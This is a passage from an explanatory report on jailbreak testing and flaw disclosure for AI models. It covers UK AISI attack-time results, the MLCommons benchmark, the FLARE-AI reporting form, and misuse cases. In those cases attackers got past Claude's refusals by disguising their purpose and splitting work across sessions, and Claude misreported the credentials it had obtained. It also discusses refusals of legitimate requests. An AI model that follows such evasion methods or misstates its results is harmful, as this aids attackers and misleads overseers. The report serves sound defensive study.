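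The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes testers at UK AISI sending a model thousands of automated prompts until it gave them instructions for a lethal mixture. OpenAI tries to capture this persistence in a separate test, where automated attackers talk to the model and adapt to its answers. If the attackers get *n* attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

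A jailbreak's breadth also matters, because an attacker planning something complicated will need many answers. UK AISI measures how long its experts take to find their first universal jailbreak. This measure reflects both how hard the jailbreak is to find and how broadly it works, and readers can understand it without knowing which prompts the testers used.

The answers also have to be useful. A jailbroken model may comply but produce nonsense, or write so vaguely that a competent attacker learns nothing. OpenAI therefore rates a jailbreak in two steps. Testers first check how much forbidden behaviour it unlocks. If it unlocks any, they use a benchmark of exploit-writing tasks to measure how much ability the model has lost. UK AISI applies a similar standard when it publishes how long it took to find a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak's answers must be nearly as accurate as those of a similarly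 capable model without safeguards. The Institute notes that even then, compliance may not indicate risk, because it doesn't show whether a novice could use the answer.

These measures mean little without a count of harmless requests refused, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on all of them. OpenAI says that some of the better jailbreak scores of GPT-6 Luna, one of its smaller models, may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. The trade-off also appears in a test of Astra by the biosecurity group SecureBio. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of benign requests answered fell from 99% to 95.3%.

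This gives developers a commercial reason to test refusals. Fable 5 has a wide safety margin for computer security, and Anthropic diverts most biology and chemistry requests to a less capable model. Anthropic hopes to narrow both restrictions later, but to do so with any confidence, it needs to know which requests near the boundary attackers could use to get past the safeguards.

### Hours to a universal jailbreak

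UK AISI's few results are the best public evidence on how well refusals and classifiers withstand skilled attackers. The table lists those for named or directly compared models, newest first.

| Made public | Model | Requests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Long computer security tasks | No universal jailbreak in a brief initial test, but progress towards one |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Computer security | Universal jailbreak after six hours |
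| December 2025 | The later of two unnamed models | Biological misuse | Universal jailbreak after more than seven hours |
| December 2025 | The earlier of the two, released six months before | Biological misuse | Universal jailbreak after ten minutes |

The Fable 5 result comes from Anthropic's launch announcement. Anthropic also ran a bug bounty in which outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Those hours aren't comparable with the Institute's, because bounty hunters of unknown skill may find less in a thousand hours than a specialist team finds in a week, as the Institute's progress in a brief test suggests.

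The Institute developed a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the Institute from checking whether the final version worked. The case is good evidence that expert testers can find serious weaknesses, but it does little to show that their findings led to a fix.

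The widely quoted claim that safeguards became about 40 times harder to break in six months comes from tests of the two unnamed models. It is accurate for those models but is weak evidence of a trend. In the ten-minute case the testers found and applied a jailbreak that was already public, while in the seven-hour case they had to develop a new one. Much of the difference may come from whether anyone had blocked the known jailbreaks. Both results also concern biological misuse, which developers defend against more heavily than almost anything else.

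Xander Davies, who leads the Institute's red team, calls attack time "a pretty rough metric" in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). He described a model that took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Attack times for recent models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. With this much variation, the drop in attack time from seven hours in December to six in the spring doesn't show that safeguards got worse. The requests were also different, and the testers had had more practice.

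The spread is a reason to test each model in each area. Someone who read only the biology result could greatly overestimate the strength of a model's other refusals. A model's general ability is also a poor guide to its resistance. UK AISI compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attack in a public competition and found almost no correlation (R² = 0.097), meaning that differences in ability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance in that data. Developers can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to jailbreak.

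### The MLCommons benchmark

Expert hours are expensive to collect and hard for others to repeat. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that runs AI benchmarks, has been trying to build a test that gives the same result whichever organisation runs it. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal et al., 2026) describes the test's current design.

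In the benchmark, testers first give a system a set of harmful requests in plain form and record how often it responds safely. They then rewrite the same requests as jailbreak attempts and test the same system again. The drop in the rate of safe responses is the resilience gap. If a system responded safely to 95 of 100 plain requests and 70 of the 100 rewritten ones, the gap would be 25 percentage points. Without the plain run, testers couldn't tell whether the attacks caused the 30 unsafe responses or the system would have given them anyway.

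Readers need both scores because the gap alone can mislead. A system that responded safely to only 40 plain requests and 38 rewritten ones would have a gap of two points and look stable despite its low scores.

Much of the design concerns which attacks to include. According to Maple and colleagues, earlier tests often used informal collections that included too many famous kinds of jailbreak and too few of the less familiar ones. A developer could train against the famous kinds and score well without making its model much safer. The new method assigns each attack to exactly one category, based on how it manipulates the model, and samples across the categories. It also reports results for each category separately, partly because the automated judges that grade responses may do well on most attacks but miss harmful answers to one kind.

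There are no scores from this design yet. MLCommons states that "This is not a Benchmark release" and that it chose to lay foundations before publishing anything like a leaderboard. The design also covers only single messages to a system with no memory of earlier ones. It leaves out long conversations, which OpenAI tests separately, prompt injection through outside material, and flaws in the serving infrastructure. A good score would therefore show that a system resists known kinds of single-message attack, but not how long an expert would need to find a new one.

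### The British proposal

A benchmark tests for attacks that somebody has already classified. To learn of new attacks after release, a developer needs a way for outsiders to report them. On 2 September 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and UK AISI published a proposal for this, *From bugs to bypasses*. It adapts the way companies already take reports of software flaws to what it calls safeguard bypasses.

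The proposal covers two kinds of programme, which Professional Security calls Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes and Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes. It draws on the NCSC's vulnerability disclosure toolkit and on the Institute's experience judging a public competition to attack AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the two agencies saw promise in bounties that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently launched. The agencies expected such programmes to help keep safeguards effective after release, and to give researchers practice and get them into the habit of disclosing responsibly.

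The agencies attached the condition that a developer should have good basic security practices before it invites reports, because it may otherwise mishandle them. They also said it should review its own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds before opening the programme, which also avoids paying outsiders for things its staff could have found. The scope should make clear to participants what counts as success. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing them.

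This last condition addresses part of Google's complaint that its staff struggled to reproduce jailbreaks. If a report includes an identifier for the conversation, staff can read what the model produced even if they can't reproduce it. But the identifier doesn't help them determine whether two jailbreaks are the same or how to fix either one.

The agencies warned that sorting and managing reports could take a lot of work, and that having such a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. They also didn't know how to judge a bypass's severity when the deployment is unknown, how companies should cooperate on an attack that works on several models, what incentives to offer, or how public a programme should be. As reported, the proposal adapts the customs of vulnerability disclosure but leaves open whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability in the CVE sense. A developer could accept it and still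 agree with NVIDIA that a jailbreak doesn't belong on the CVE list.

### Does the testing ever end?

Critics of refusal red-teaming say it never finishes, and the people who do it agree. By its December 2025 report, UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Anthropic thinks preventing them completely is probably impossible, and mathematical proofs support that view. The critics would be right to call the work hopeless if its aim were a model that nobody could jailbreak.

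Anthropic says it aims to make the remaining jailbreaks require enough time and resources that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. Microsoft's red team, whose experience supports much of the case for testing whole systems, also judges security work by the time and resources an attack requires. The reply succeeds only if testing increases what attackers need, and there is some evidence that it does.

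Some of that evidence comes from how developers used the findings. In one collaboration, UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering fixes, others to changes in policy enforcement or further classifier training. OpenAI also used UK AISI's universal jailbreaks to measure and strengthen its monitoring. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, say more generally that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak.

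Fixes also accumulate, because a developer can keep old jailbreaks and run them against each new model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes this regression testing, and the later system card reports no material setbacks on the old jailbreaks. Testers may soon find a new jailbreak, as critics expect, but an attacker who relies on last year's will have to find another. The Institute's ten-minute result shows what happens when a known jailbreak isn't fixed.

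This kind of effort does make new jailbreaks harder to find, to judge by OpenAI's latest tests. Four private red-teaming firms tested Astra's safeguards with privileged access, which included feedback on which stage had blocked a request. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches did find some that got the model to help with exploits, and the company says it put mitigations in place. One measured part of those searches used an estimated 200,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours, counting only the model under test. For the previous generation, OpenAI reported spending more than 700,000 such hours looking for universal jailbreaks. These are the developer's own tests, and the money spent on a search doesn't show how little someone else might have spent to find a jailbreak.

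It is also hard to separate the effect of testing from everything else developers did. UK AISI links the improvement in biology to better safety training, extra monitoring and more effort to find and quickly fix universal jailbreaks, all introduced together. Davies likewise credits targeted investment by companies. A classifier might have produced much of the gain even if nobody had attacked it. Testing clearly helps by showing whether the other measures worked.

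Davies said that each time defenders made progress, his team developed more sophisticated attacks, and he thought the field was a long way from solving the problem. In February 2026 the Institute announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation could bring the effort of finding jailbreaks back down, at least for attackers who can build or obtain such tools.

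Even without automation, seven hours is one working day for one expert. A criminal group can spare that, and once it has a universal jailbreak it can share it with almost no effort. The Institute expects a novice to take far longer, so the barrier probably keeps out more amateurs than professionals. The delay helps against professionals mainly if the developer notices the attempts or shuts the jailbreak down soon after its first use. OpenAI argues that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, so an attacker needs the jailbreak to keep working while the developer watches for it. Anthropic requires that all traffic on its Mythos-class models be kept for 30 days, partly to detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests.

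The published hours count only the time spent finding a jailbreak, but its value to an attacker also depends on how long it keeps working. Anthropic had a new classifier ready for the Amazon researchers' jailbreak by the end of June, about two and a half weeks after the US government acted on the report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

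## The case for one flaw-reporting system for both

Anthropic could build a classifier against the Amazon researchers' jailbreak because the company had heard about it. An outsider who finds something similar may not know whom to tell, or whether a security desk will accept a report that isn't about a software bug. Some researchers argue that people should be able to report a finding whether or not it counts as a vulnerability, and that recipients can decide that once they have the report.

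One reason for a single system is that the person who finds a flaw often can't tell whether it lies in the model or in the software around it. Suppose a customer asks the bookkeeping assistant about her own invoice and gets a stranger's bank details. The serving software may have mixed up two sessions, or the model may have repeated something from its training data. NVIDIA would want a CVE for the session bug but not for the memorised data. The two look identical on the customer's screen, and she would need the company's logs to tell them apart.

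### From vulnerabilities to flaws

*Securing AI*, a paper from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, makes an early version of the argument. It compares the weaknesses of machine-learning systems with ordinary software vulnerabilities. A patch for a machine-learning system often fixes only part of the problem, and it may be expensive or make the system perform worse. Some vendors can't or won't fix their systems at all. Systems also adapt to their users, so a weakness may exist in one customer's copy but not in another's.

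As a result, CSET expects users to do more of the protective work. It wants people who disclose a weakness to inform users and suggest mitigations, instead of telling only the vendor and waiting for a patch. The bookkeeping company counts as a user here because it can tighten its own classifier.

CSET also observed that attacks on machine learning were brittle and had caused less disruption in practice than in the laboratory. That no longer describes jailbreaks well. Some of the obstacles it listed, such as changing light and redundant sensors, hinder attacks on camera systems but did not affect UK AISI's universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5.

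CSET still used the term "vulnerability". *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed a wider term, "flaw", defined as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. If a developer documents that its model declines requests for malware, the bookkeeping jailbreak is a flaw, and nobody has to show that a computer lost confidentiality, integrity or availability.

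It is hard to tell a flaw from an ordinary mistake, because users expect a statistical model to make some mistakes. If one spam message gets through a filter, a report about it is of little use, but a report that describes an easy way to get messages past the filter is valuable. Cattell and colleagues therefore want reports to meet a statistical standard, though they accept that some failures are intolerable even once.

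Cattell and colleagues also expect disputes. A vendor can reject a valid report by claiming that its error rate is normal, and outsiders can't check. Someone may also send a damning report about a system that works as it should. They would refer such cases to an independent panel. Developers would write longer model cards, the documents that describe a model's intended uses and limits, so that the panel has something to judge by. A developer could still promise very little in its card. Cattell and colleagues' partial remedy is to bring common uses into scope even if the developer didn't foresee them.

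The existing system had already treated similar findings differently. Cattell and colleagues cite a weakness in a Proofpoint product that an attacker could exploit by building a copy of its model. It received a CVE. When the firm Skylight Cyber found a weakness in Cylance's malware detector, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a team at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, published a note about it, but the weakness received no CVE.

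### Three demands in 2025

In March 2025 Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, and 33 co-authors published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise what it demands:

- Outside researchers should follow rules of good-faith testing and file a standard flaw report.
- Developers should run reporting programmes that accept safety flaws as well as security flaws, and should promise not to take legal action against researchers who keep to the rules.
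- A new Disclosure Coordination Center should pass each report to everyone who may have to act on it, including app developers and the sites that host models.

The case for a single reporting system is mostly practical. A developer's terms of service may forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, so researchers who report a flaw may be admitting that they broke those terms. Many researchers report nothing, and others tell only one developer, even though similar models from other companies often have the same flaw. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes the usual alternatives as a discreet email that leads nowhere or a public shaming on social media. Longpre says neither ensures a fix.

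The standard report would cover the system, the time, the flaw, how to reproduce it and which policy it violates. If the flaw lies in what a model writes, the report should also state how often the bad output appears. This would help with Google's trouble in reproducing jailbreaks, because staff who know the rate can judge how long to keep trying. If a prompt works in 1% of tries and the tries are independent, staff would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the output at least once.

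Not all developers have accepted the broader scope. Staff from 24 organisations, including Google, helped write the paper, but the reward programme Google started seven months later excluded jailbreaks.

### Twelve ways to report a flaw

In *FLARE-AI* (short for Flaw Reporting for AI), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) turned the idea of a standard report into an open-source web form. Before settling on its design, they compared 12 existing reporting systems. These included the systems of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE, several public databases of AI incidents, and an OECD framework that isn't yet a public form. They found five recurring problems.

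| Problem | Finding | FLARE-AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters can't find the right channel | Many AI researchers didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels | A page that lists 15 reporting systems and explains when to use each |
| Channels differ in what they accept | Some take only vulnerabilities, others only incidents, and their categories don't match | Every kind of flaw is in scope |
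| Forms collect inconsistent information | The number of fields ranges from 7 to 53, and most forms have no set place for details such as the model's version | Six required fields, with up to 30 in all |
| Reports stay with the first recipient | There is little evidence that developers share reports with competitors | One report can go to several recipients |
| Reporters get little guidance on illegal material | Only one of the 12 systems explained what to do about child sexual abuse material | A screening question that stops such reports and directs the reporter to the authorities |

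A report that names only "Claude" doesn't tell staff exactly what failed. Developers told the team that the name can mean several model families and versions, with or without extended thinking, which people reach through a website, an API or another company's product. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the reporter has already made the flaw public, although recipients said they need to know this to decide what is urgent. Three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports.

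Between June and August 2025 the team also consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations. Academics were the largest group, with 14 people, and nine people came from AI developers. Red-teamers and security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found. They wanted a short form, while the people who would receive the reports wanted more detail.

Some of the resulting changes were small but sensible. The heading "Policy violations" became "Potential policy violations", because the first wording seemed to imply that the reporter had done something wrong. The form also gained separate severity ratings for individuals and for society, after academics pointed out that a chatbot's flattery may do little harm to one user but serious harm across millions.

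These consultations are reasonable evidence that the form suits its intended users, but weaker evidence that organisations will act on the reports they receive, because several of those consulted also helped build the form. The paper's co-authors include staff of CERT/CC and Google.

### Reporting the bookkeeping jailbreak

The researcher who got malware instructions from the bookkeeping assistant would start the form by answering three yes-or-no questions. The flaw hasn't caused harm yet, because the researcher kept the instructions private. Someone with bad intent could use it. It doesn't involve child sexual abuse material, so the researcher can continue with the report.

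The answers about harm and bad intent sort reports into four types: real-world incidents, security incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards. The jailbreak has a possible attacker but has caused no harm so far, so it is reported as a vulnerability, and NVIDIA's objection does not arise. The label means much less here than on the CVE list, because Longpre and colleagues define a hazard and a vulnerability in the same words, as conditions that may lead to an incident, and distinguish them by which profession uses the term.

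Because misuse is possible, the researcher now sees questions about the attacker, such as what access an attack would require. Someone reporting a biased answer that nobody could exploit would skip these questions. The required fields are an identifier for the reporter, the affected system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. The researcher needn't leave contact details. Optional fields cover the steps to reproduce the jailbreak, how often it works and whether the researcher plans to publish it.

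The researcher may have to choose "unknown" for the affected system, because the company doesn't identify the assistant's model on its website. The team added that option after its consultations. The form normally uses the model's name to find its developer, so without the name the developer may never get the report.

The AI developer also doesn't have the logs, because the bookkeeping company runs the model on its own machines. A session identifier is therefore no use to the developer, which would have to rely on the steps in the report or on the company's help.

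At the end, the researcher can download the report as a file that other organisations' programs can read. FLARE-AI's server doesn't store it by default. The researcher can send it personally or choose from a list of developers, agencies and databases, some of which the form preselects based on the answers. The software can then rearrange the answers to suit each recipient, so CERT/CC, for example, would get them in the layout of its own vulnerability reports. FLARE-AI also has fields that match those of a CVE record, but Longpre and colleagues describe these for prompt injection, model extraction and data poisoning, and don't mention jailbreaks.

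### From the form to VINCE

When FLARE-AI launched on 1 July 2026, it couldn't yet send reports directly to most organisations. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, called it a demo and said that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from it. For the rest, FLARE-AI gives the researcher a file to send and a list of suitable recipients. The paper's diagram shows more partners, but it depicts commitments rather than working connections, which Zhu and colleagues were still building.

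One connection leads to VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, which CERT/CC uses to handle reports of software flaws. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists from CERT/CC and a sister team for AI security incidents then review the report and, "if warranted", arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators.

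Lauren McIlvenny, a technical director at the university's Software Engineering Institute and an adviser to FLARE-AI, thinks the main benefit is being able to look across products. Someone who finds a problem in one system usually doesn't check whether other vendors have the same weakness. Her colleagues can check, then issue CVE numbers and vulnerability notes to warn the affected vendors and users.

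Reporting the bookkeeping jailbreak through VINCE would postpone the argument over whether it is a vulnerability. CERT/CC would still have to apply the CVE rules before it assigned a number, but by then its staff would have read the report. They could ask the company which model it uses and contact the developer. They could also publish a note without a CVE number, as CERT/CC did for Cylance. CERT/CC has already published a note on two jailbreaks.

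The same route would help less with the code-execution bug on the company's server, because its finder can already tell the maintainers of the serving software, who know how to publish a fix and request a CVE number. A common form mainly helps people who have no obvious place to send their findings or can't tell what kind of finding they have. Separate channels can remain behind the form, and others have proposed a clearinghouse specifically for jailbreaks.

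### Too many reports to read

A form that accepts every kind of flaw could overwhelm its recipients. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the company Humane Intelligence, raised this problem with WIRED (Knight, 2026, *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*). She thinks FLARE-AI could be useful but expects that many of the reported issues may not be serious.

Bug bounties already have this problem, largely because researchers now use AI to find bugs and write reports. Ng (2026) writes in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* that HackenProof, a bounty platform for cryptocurrency software, received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter of 2026, 2.4 times as many as in the previous December. Ng also writes that reports to HackerOne, a much broader platform, rose by 22% in a single quarter. Some of the additional reports describe real vulnerabilities, but many are invalid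 or duplicates.

Apple responded by limiting how many reports each researcher could submit. According to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*, an Italian startup then found a flaw that could give an attacker full control of a Mac but couldn't report it because Apple had blocked it from submitting more reports. Bad reports can therefore lead even a very rich company to turn away good ones.

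FLARE-AI pays no rewards, which removes one motive for sending junk reports, but it also makes them easier to send. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a researcher who wants to tell a dozen organisations about a flaw may now spend a day or more filling in forms. If one submission replaces those forms, a dozen teams may each have to read the same weak report. The bounty platforms' countermeasures would be awkward to copy because FLARE-AI's designers want to keep anonymity and remove obstacles. HackerOne now makes researchers verify their identity, and one cryptocurrency project requires them to destroy a token for each report they want considered for a bounty.

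Duplicates are a particular problem with jailbreaks, as Google found. Security researchers warned Longpre's team that slight variations on one prompt could flood the system, and suggested software that compares reports by meaning. The paper's list of changes made after the consultations doesn't include such software. Immunefi, another bounty platform, now has a tool that flags duplicates before researchers submit them, so a similar tool may be feasible for FLARE-AI. It would probably work less well for jailbreaks than for bugs in code.

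The best defence of broad intake is that reports submitted through one system can still go to different teams. A security team could take only vulnerability reports and leave complaints about misinformation to others. This depends on reporters classifying their own findings correctly, and the sample report in the FLARE-AI paper shows how uncertain that can be. It describes researchers who used OpenAI's public interface to work out part of the company's secret model weights. They did so as a test, but the report is labelled as a real-world incident in which harm has occurred. The label is defensible, since the researchers did learn something OpenAI had kept secret, but anyone sorting reports by label would find this experiment among cases in which people had been hurt.

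Someone therefore has to check the reports and merge duplicates before they spread. Security specialists made the same point in July 2026 about Gold Eagle, the US government's planned clearinghouse for software flaws found by AI. In TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan*, Joshua Copeland, a security director at the software company Crescendo, says the clearinghouse will need duplicate detection, minimum standards of evidence and independent validation. FLARE-AI's six required fields don't include evidence or steps to reproduce a flaw. CERT/CC can do some of the checking for reports sent through VINCE, but a report sent straight to five developers reaches them unchecked.

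### Reports that nobody has to act on

Nobody has to act on a FLARE-AI report. The CVE rules let a supervising body step in when a CNA ignores a request, but FLARE-AI has no equivalent. Longpre and colleagues recall that an independent panel settled disputes in a trial of coordinated flaw disclosure at the hacker conference DEF CON 32. FLARE-AI's design doesn't include such a panel either.

In the bookkeeping jailbreak, the company could say the developer should have trained the model better, and the developer could say the company set its classifier too loosely. CERT/CC can bring them together, but it can't retrain the model or change the threshold. Both firms would have good reasons to act, since neither wants its name attached to malware, but a shared report doesn't settle which should pay for the fix.

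There may be nobody who can fix every copy of an open-weight model. CSET's advice to inform users is most useful in that case, because users can at least add a classifier or restrict the model's tools. FLARE-AI doesn't publish the reports it generates, so users will hear about a flaw only if the reporter or a recipient tells them.

Under a US bill introduced in June 2026, NIST, in consultation with CISA, would set up a voluntary programme to collect and track AI flaws, with common definitions and a national database (summarised in the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*). Members of the FLARE-AI group consulted on the bill, according to Knight. The programme would have the official backing that Chowdhury considers important, but because it is voluntary, it wouldn't oblige developers to repair anything. NIST also can't keep up with the software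 vulnerabilities it already receives.

It is too early to know whether FLARE-AI speeds up repairs. Longpre and colleagues leave its effect on reporting rates, triage and coordination to future research. Since the launch, nobody appears to have published how many reports people have filed, how many reached a recipient or whether any led to a fix.

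## Where harm has come from, and what testers miss

FLARE-AI has published no figures on which AI flaws hurt people, so the evidence comes from organisations that collect it for other reasons. People who favour refusal testing can cite AI developers' accounts of customers they have banned for misuse, while people who favour system testing can cite government agencies' lists of software flaws that attackers are known to exploit.

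### An espionage campaign run through Claude

Anthropic reported the best-known misuse case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to the company, a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002 used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

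The group's human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. But Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work, but the operators lied about who they were and what the work was for, and each task looked legitimate on its own. A tester who checked only whether Claude refused openly criminal requests could have seen it refuse them and missed this problem. Monitoring caught the campaign after refusals had failed to stop it. Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection, but some intrusions had already succeeded.

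The case weakens the argument that a jailbreak only gives text to the person who asked for it, because Claude ran commands on the systems of people who had never used the model.

Anthropic has the logs, so its evidence of what happened in the accounts is strong. It inferred Claude's share of the work partly from the rate of requests, which at times reached several operations per second. It can't see what the group did with other tools, and since it doesn't name the victims, outsiders can't easily check its claims. The report also doesn't establish how many of the intrusions a well-funded state group would have managed without Claude. The group relied mostly on freely available security-testing tools.

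The break-ins also depended on ordinary security failures. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) report in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that Claude exploited a request forgery flaw in a public web server, the same type of flaw that Microsoft's red team found in a video product. Fixing that server might have stopped the intrusion. But the server belonged to the victim, so system red-teaming of Anthropic's product would not have found the flaw. Of the two kinds of AI red-teaming, only tests of refusals and the safeguards around them could have helped this victim.

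### Criminals, a hacktivist and a weapons cell

Misuse by less skilled people is better evidence that the model contributed something than misuse by a state espionage service, which can hire programmers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware made with AI. The seller would probably have struggled to write it alone.

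Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. One affiliate broke into a software supplier and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

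A single French-speaking hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets connected with European politics. The stolen data included about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, some of which listed people's political opinions. With Claude's help, the hacktivist also built a service for looking up people affiliated with the targeted political movement by name.

In the case closest to political violence, a cell in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The cell hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions. It test-fired a guided rocket, and the test apparently failed, because within hours members were asking Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell deployed a working weapon. The case is good evidence that determined people can get past safeguards, but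 nobody has linked it to an injury.

These cases aren't all jailbreaks. Anthropic describes what the attackers in the criminal operations did in much more detail than which safeguards they had to get past. In two biology cases, on venoms and toxins, the classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic designed it to keep novices from making known weapons, but these were scientists working on new compounds, and the company doesn't accuse them of intending harm. A red-teamer looking for jailbreaks would have had little to report, because the safeguards were working as designed.

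Two other biology cases show the value and limits of refusals. Anthropic's biology classifier blocked requests from a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, so the platform's developer began sending sensitive requests to a competitor's model. A bird flu researcher did weeks of planning with Anthropic's weakest models because classifiers on the better ones blocked the work. Anthropic judges that the help was mostly clerical. People who are refused do look elsewhere, as advocates of system testing say, but what they find may be less useful.

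Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos-class models in the period. That is encouraging for strong safeguards, but Fable 5 had been public for less than three months and was suspended for part of that time.

### Software flaws that attackers used

CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities when it has evidence that attackers have used it. Several entries from 2026 concern software that companies install around language models. One such program is LiteLLM, which passes requests to models from different providers and so often stores the keys to a company's accounts with those providers.

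Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM to its Known Exploited*, reports an SQL injection flaw in how LiteLLM checked the keys that callers must present to LiteLLM itself. The flaw let attackers read LiteLLM's database and possibly change it, and they began exploiting it within days of its disclosure in April. CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog in May. In June it added a second LiteLLM flaw, which let any logged-in user run commands on the host machine, according to The Hacker News (2026).

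Langflow, a program for building AI applications out of ready-made parts, has a similar record. Qualys' *CISA Added Langflow Vulnerability to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog (CVE-2026-33017)* describes a flaw that let outsiders run code on the server without an account. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026) reports that in August CISA listed another flaw, in versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0, that attackers could also exploit without an account.

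These entries are a good argument for system testing, because security testers already know how to look for flaws of these kinds, and refusal training would not have prevented any of them. But a listing in the catalogue shows only that someone exploited the flaw, not how many organisations were harmed or what they lost, so there is less evidence of harm to particular people here than in Anthropic's case studies.

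### When a stolen key leads to misuse

Some attacks support both sides of the argument. Anthropic reports that several groups used prompt injection against companies' LiteLLM installations to steal their API keys, the credentials that let a program use a model at the owner's expense. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked an AI vendor's evaluation sandbox, an isolated test environment, in a similar way and obtained the vendor's keys for several model providers. Another campaign from the same infrastructure attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. The criminal wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it.

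One ShinyHunters affiliate spent about three weeks using a key stolen from a victim to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. This activity appeared under the names of the keys' legitimate owners.

Better permissions in the victim's software would have kept the thief from getting the key, and stronger refusals and monitoring at the AI developer would have made the stolen key less useful. Anyone who counts harms by type has to put such a case in one category or count it twice.

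### Why nobody can compare the counts

The largest published count of AI misuse is hard to compare with CISA's catalogue. Guru and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified these accounts. The 832 are a subset of the accounts Anthropic banned, chosen because their records were detailed enough to classify the techniques used.

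The number of accounts also doesn't measure the number of victims. Of the 832 users, 574 (69%) used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, while only 54 (6.5%) used it to move through a network they had already entered. Anthropic usually can't tell what happened to the malware. The share of accounts it rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

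CISA counts flaws, and a single flaw may expose thousands of machines or very few. Its catalogue lists only flaws that have a CVE number, so a jailbreak without one can't appear there, however much damage someone does with it.

Both records have large gaps. Someone who misuses an open-weight model at home leaves no logs with the model's developer, and a company may not notice that an intruder came in through its AI software. Anthropic says it picked its case studies for being notable and new, so they can't show what typical misuse looks like. Neither record includes the harm that safeguards and timely updates prevented.

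There is therefore little evidence that one kind of failure has caused more harm than the other. The cases do show that jailbreaks can cause harm and that attackers don't ignore the software around models. Testers who try one forbidden question at a time can also miss a good deal, because GTG-1002 and the Yemeni cell both spread their work over many tasks. A realistic test would do the same and measure how long the developer took to notice.

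### How instructions shape what testers find

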